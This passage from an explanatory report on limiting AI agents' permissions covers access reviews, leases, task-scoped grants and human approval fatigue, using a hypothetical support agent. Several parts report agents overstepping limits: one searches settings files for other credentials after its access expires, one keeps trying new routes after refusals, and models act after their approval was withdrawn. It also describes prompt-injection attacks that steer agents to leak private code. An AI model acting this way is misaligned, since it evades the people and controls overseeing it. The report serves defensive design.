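The last column makes a large difference. If the 3,461 undecided entitlements in the campaign that Groll and colleagues studied had been leases, all of them would have expired, far more than the reviewers marked for removal. Some people would have lost rights they needed, because a reviewer's failure to decide doesn't show whether a right is still needed.

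### Reviewing riskier agents more often

AWS advises companies to review agents frequently if they have broad permissions, access to production data or tools that can make changes, and less often if they only look up information. It also recommends a recorded sign-off for each formal review, but lets companies set the interval between reviews.

A risk-based review schedule need not create more work. Suppose a company reviews each of its 100 agents every quarter, which takes 400 reviews a year. It could instead review the 20 riskiest agents monthly and the other 80 twice a year, which also takes 400. If reviewers caught everything, an unneeded permission would last two weeks on average on the risky agents and three months on the others, compared with six weeks on all agents under the quarterly schedule.

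If the support agent were on the monthly list, its access to the contracts folder would come up for review at the end of May, a month after the trial ended. The head of support would say that the trial was over, and an administrator would remove the access. The agent would have had one month of unneeded access, compared with the eight it had by the end of the year without a review.

The risk rating can also go out of date. In January the support agent could only read tickets, so the slow timetable would have been reasonable. If nobody changed the rating in August, the agent would still be on that timetable even though it could issue refunds. AWS claims that ongoing monitoring catches drift before it accumulates, but gives no measurements.

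### Reviewing when something changes

AWS Config, the main AWS tool for this, detects changes to an agent's policies and roles almost immediately and can alert the security team. In a July 2026 security blog post, Microsoft recommends that companies reapprove an agent's access when its workflow changes "materially", but it doesn't define the word.

Okta's *Security access reviews* describes a feature for responding to security events. An administrator can start a review manually, or software can start one through an API. The review covers nearly everything the user can access, lists the most sensitive and unusual access first, and includes an AI-generated summary. The assigned reviewer can revoke access and restore it while the review is open. Okta says these reviews help find access problems faster, but it gives no figures. The documentation covers user access and does not mention agents.

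Suppose the support agent's company sends an alert whenever the agent's role changes. In August an administrator adds the refund role, and a security analyst compares the role's permissions with the request, which mentions only refunds. The analyst asks the head of support whether the agent should also change e-mail addresses and export contacts. She says no, and the administrator replaces the role with a smaller one. The agent has the two unneeded permissions for a day or two, rather than for the last five months of the year, as it did without the alert.

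The same alert would have missed the contracts folder and the old ticket system, where only the agent's needs changed. To catch those, the company would have to connect reviews to events outside its access management software.

| Event | What could start the review | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A change to the agent's list of tools | What can the agent do with this tool and its existing rights together? |
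| A changed model | A new model name in the agent's settings | Does the new model choose powerful tools more often? |
| A new owner | A change in the owner's personnel record | Can the new owner explain what each right is for? |
| The end of a project | A closed project or a retired system | Which rights did the agent receive for it? |
| An anomaly | A security alert | Should the access stop while somebody investigates? |

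Some changes would not set off any of these triggers. An alert based only on a tool's name and version number would miss the silent changes Kraishan found in many MCP servers. But an alert for every small change would soon give reviewers another long list to click through.

A review after an anomaly may also come too late. The thief who used Cloudflare's Drift token exported the support cases in just over three minutes. For an event like that, software would have to suspend the access first and let a person decide whether to restore it.

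### Access that ends by itself

Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable and putting time limits on its permissions. The agent has a minimal role by default. When a workflow needs more, the agent gets a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, and it returns to the minimal role when the workflow ends. Microsoft gives no results from using this approach, but the mechanisms for it exist. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that an application connected to GitHub can get a token that expires after one hour and works only for named repositories and permissions.

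A lease would have suited the contracts trial. In April the administrator would have granted access to the folder until the end of the month, choosing the end date while the reason for the access was still fresh. The access would have ended on 1 May without anyone having to remember to remove it. If the trial had continued, the head of support would have asked for a new date.

Leases work less well when nobody knows the end date. The company did not know in March when it would switch to its new ticket system. A three-month lease, renewed in June and September, would have kept the agent's access to the old system until the end of November, two months after the agent last needed it. The refund role is a harder case because somebody will renew it as long as the agent issues refunds. Each renewal will include the e-mail and export rights, which the agent never needed, unless somebody narrows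 the grant.

*Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, found almost no mechanisms for revoking agents' permissions or letting them expire, and almost no work on retiring a token once the authority behind it has lapsed. Only 27 of the works included any way to undo what an agent had done. The survey covers research on agents' memory and stored state, so it does not show that commercial identity products lack these functions.

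### Predicting what a task needs

A task-scoped grant could leave out the e-mail and export rights, because software would choose a new set of permissions for each ticket. Its value depends on how well the software chooses. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested those choices on 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. A language model wrote the tasks, and each is labeled with the permissions it requires, out of a possible 15.

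Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model reads the description and gives a probability for each permission. The software grants a permission if its probability is high enough, and riskier permissions require a higher probability. Separately, each department has a fixed limit on which permissions its agents can ever have.

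Noyan measures the access withheld by giving high-risk permissions a weight of 3, medium-risk ones 2 and low-risk ones 1, for a total of 31 across all 15 permissions. The table shows the share of this total that each method withheld and how often it refused something the task needed.

| Method | Weighted access withheld | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
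| Trained model | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both together | 84.4% | 23% |

Choosing permissions by task withheld three times as much access as choosing them by department, but it left more than a fifth of tasks without access they needed. The test covered only 100 tasks, so the true share for similar tasks could plausibly be between about 16% and 32%.

The 84.4% counts every permission withheld, including those the task needed, so a program that granted nothing would score 100%. The permissions that the model granted correctly had an average total weight of about 4.4 per task, so even a perfect program could have withheld no more than 86%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from comparing the program with an agent that has all 15 permissions, when a typical task needs few. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came entirely from two tasks in which it blocked a permission that the task needed.

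Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model that saw only six examples, left 11% of tasks without a needed permission and gave 42% of all tasks at least one they didn't need. At the same thresholds, RoBERTa left 21% without a needed permission and gave 23% an unneeded one. Using a fixed list of allowed cases for the external e-mail permission cut RoBERTa's 21% to 18%.

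Another set of rules banned dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules made no difference when the trained model worked normally. When Noyan removed the model and relied on the ceilings, the rules cut the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

Noyan did not measure running costs or delays. Published benchmarks that he cites suggest that a model like RoBERTa would take well under a second and that Haiku would take 0.6 to 1 second to begin answering. Staff time would probably be the larger burden. If the support agent handled 2,000 tickets a year and lacked a permission it needed for 23% of them, somebody would have to deal with 460 tickets, or the agent would fail to finish them. The experiment also did not test expiry or tasks written by an attacker, who could word a task so that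 the model grants too much access.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested how narrow access affects attacks, on a much smaller scale. A small Llama model ran six AgentDojo tasks under broad and narrow permissions, with and without planted instructions, for 96 scheduled runs in total. Attacks succeeded more often with broad permissions, by 58 percentage points when the paired runs shared the same steps until the permissions made a difference, and by 33 points when the runs were independent. The uncertainty ranges are very wide, at 25 to 92 points and 8 to 67 points respectively. The researcher also supplied the right permissions for each task, so the test avoided the prediction problem that caused Noyan's wrongful denials.

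### Charging for extra access

An agent could also ask for more access while it works, with limits on how much it can have and for how long. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes giving each agent a small baseline, an outer limit set by its owner and a budget for everything in between. Extra rights come as leases, and the agent pays for every minute it holds them:

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

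The sum runs over the extra rights. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s depends on how many of three properties the session has: reading untrusted material, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send or change something outside. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the software refuses any right that would add the third. More powerful rights also have shorter leases, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

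The paper works through an example with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. A coding agent fixing a failed build first reads the code for six minutes, using 1.5 units a minute. It then gets write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and gives up all its access after another six minutes. The repair uses 9 + 84 = 93 units. Taking read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

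In the second case, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and it loses all eight when the budget runs out, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes. The ban on the dangerous combination stops it from publishing them. The owner receives one request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts, and that request looks suspicious for a task that was supposed to summarise issues.

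These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and the paper says they are not an empirical result. It reports no measured rates of wrongful denial, delays or effects on real agents. Nobody has yet shown that an agent would choose the cheaper plan when it sees the prices.

The support agent shows that wrongful denials could be a serious problem. Its normal work is to read tickets from strangers, look up customer records and send replies. The ceiling forbids that combination, so the agent could not answer a typical ticket without special approval. The company could divide the work between two agents and pass only checked information between them, but security would then depend on that check.

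### Whether people read the prompts

Leases and task-scoped grants can both require a person to approve requests, and people may approve them as carelessly as they approve rights in a quarterly review. If a person had to renew each of the support agent's ten rights separately, quarterly leases would require 40 decisions a year, weekly leases 520 and daily leases 3,650.

The best figures on how people respond to such requests come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are probably harmless, so neither figure shows how many approvals were wrong.

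In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its success rate did not fall during the session.

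These testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the results when it made the classifier the default on several plans, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. But the decline within a session fits the habituation that *Habituation at the Gate* found among reviewers of agents' code. Across all 400 reviewers, the approval rate for agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience and comments on individual lines fell by 22%, while approval of human-written code fell in the same projects.

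Users also find ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that about half of its active command-line users have written a rule that always allows some shell commands. Most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Too many prompts can therefore lead users to save approvals that add to permission creep. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the prompt had too little information for the user to make a sensible decision.

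People seem to look more carefully at other kinds of question. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is a poor solution rather than a dangerous one, but they have at least read it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is a more reasonable use of their time.

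Asking people to write rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

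The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything by hand and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so postponed most decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through themselves.

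None of these studies tested the renewal of expiring permissions. A manager who gets one renewal request a quarter may read it more carefully than a developer who gets dozens of prompts a day. But nothing in the evidence suggests that asking the same person the same question more often would improve the answers, and a good deal of it suggests they would get worse.

### Renewing without asking

One reply to this objection is to let software renew a lease automatically within limits that a person has set. Whether this helps depends on the condition for renewal. If the software renews the support agent's access every hour unconditionally, the agent still has standing access, and only its key changes. If the software renews whatever access the agent has used recently, the arrangement has the same problems as right-sizing, since a single unnecessary use can keep a permission from expiring.

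A condition that the agent cannot influence works better. The company could grant and renew the agent's access to a customer's record only while that customer has an open ticket. It could also set a final date after which software can't renew the access and a person has to grant it again. The head of support would choose the condition and the final date once, and the software would then apply them automatically.

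Software could also learn from people's earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants which personal data an AI assistant may share, and trained a model that predicted their answers with 85.1% accuracy. On its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%. Such a model could save people a lot of clicking, but it would also copy their mistakes. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that approves everything predicts their decisions with 97% accuracy but provides no protection. The study also dealt with preferences about personal data, where the user's own wish is largely the right answer. That wish is a weaker guide to whether a support agent needs to export contacts.

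The other response is to have people decide only the exceptions, which is roughly how Claude Code's auto mode works. A classifier checks risky actions, and when it blocks one, the agent looks for another way. The software asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the run.

In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would be wrongly blocked 0.8 times on average. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. Anthropic does not recommend replacing careful human review of important systems with the classifier.

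Auto mode also does not change the agent's rights. The classifier decides which calls go through, but anyone who steals the agent's credentials can bypass it. A company that wants to reduce permission creep still has to remove rights or let them expire.

Reviewing only exceptions works if exceptions are rare. At Noyan's rate of 23%, the support agent's 2,000 tickets would produce 460 requests a year, over ten times the 40 decisions a year from quarterly reviews. To stay at 40, the software would have to predict the necessary permissions correctly for 98% of tickets. An agent with a narrow and repetitive job might reach that accuracy, but Noyan's results are far below it.

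### When the work outlasts the lease

Expiry is easiest when a task takes a few minutes and has a clear end. If an agent works for days, the company has to either renew its leases many times or make them long. An agent that needed write access throughout a 40-hour data migration would need 119 renewals with 20-minute leases, or 39 with one-hour leases. If each renewal had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one interruption would be 70% with 20-minute leases and 32% with one-hour leases. A single 40-hour lease would avoid these interruptions but leave the access open for the whole period, even if the agent finished early.

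An agent may also react badly to an expired lease, which can look like an ordinary login error. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that hit such an error and began searching settings files for other credentials. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the developer could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. The software should therefore tell the agent why its access ended and what it may do next.

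An agent can also lose its authority after it gets approval but before it acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release with valid approval. The owner then withdraws the approval, but a service that checks only the software and its destination will release it anyway, because neither has changed.

Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule. All five mostly went ahead when they weren't told that their authority had changed, even if they could have found out by checking. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but it prevented fewer by Qwen and Gemma. A company therefore can't rely on a long-running agent to notice that a lease has ended.

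It is safer for the service that carries out an action to check at that moment whether the agent still has permission. In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only the state of the software published all 12 releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn, while a service that also checked the approval published none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. However, every service must have up-to-date information about which approvals are current, and an agent can get around the check if any route to the data lacks it.

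Long-running agents can also carry old authority forward through memory and restarts. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested five memory systems and found that none reliably stopped returning revoked information. Some did not record the revocation, some hid it from the application, and others showed it but still returned the old information. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent that resumes from a saved state may send a slightly different version of a request it has already made. The receiving service may treat it as new, so the customer could receive two refunds from a one-time approval.

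The support agent is an extreme case because its main job has no planned end. The company can set access to customer records to expire when the ticket closes, and access for a trial to expire when the trial ends. But the agent needs permission to read the ticket queue before any ticket exists, so somebody has to decide periodically whether it should keep that permission. This is in effect an access review, except that with a lease the access ends if nobody makes the decision.
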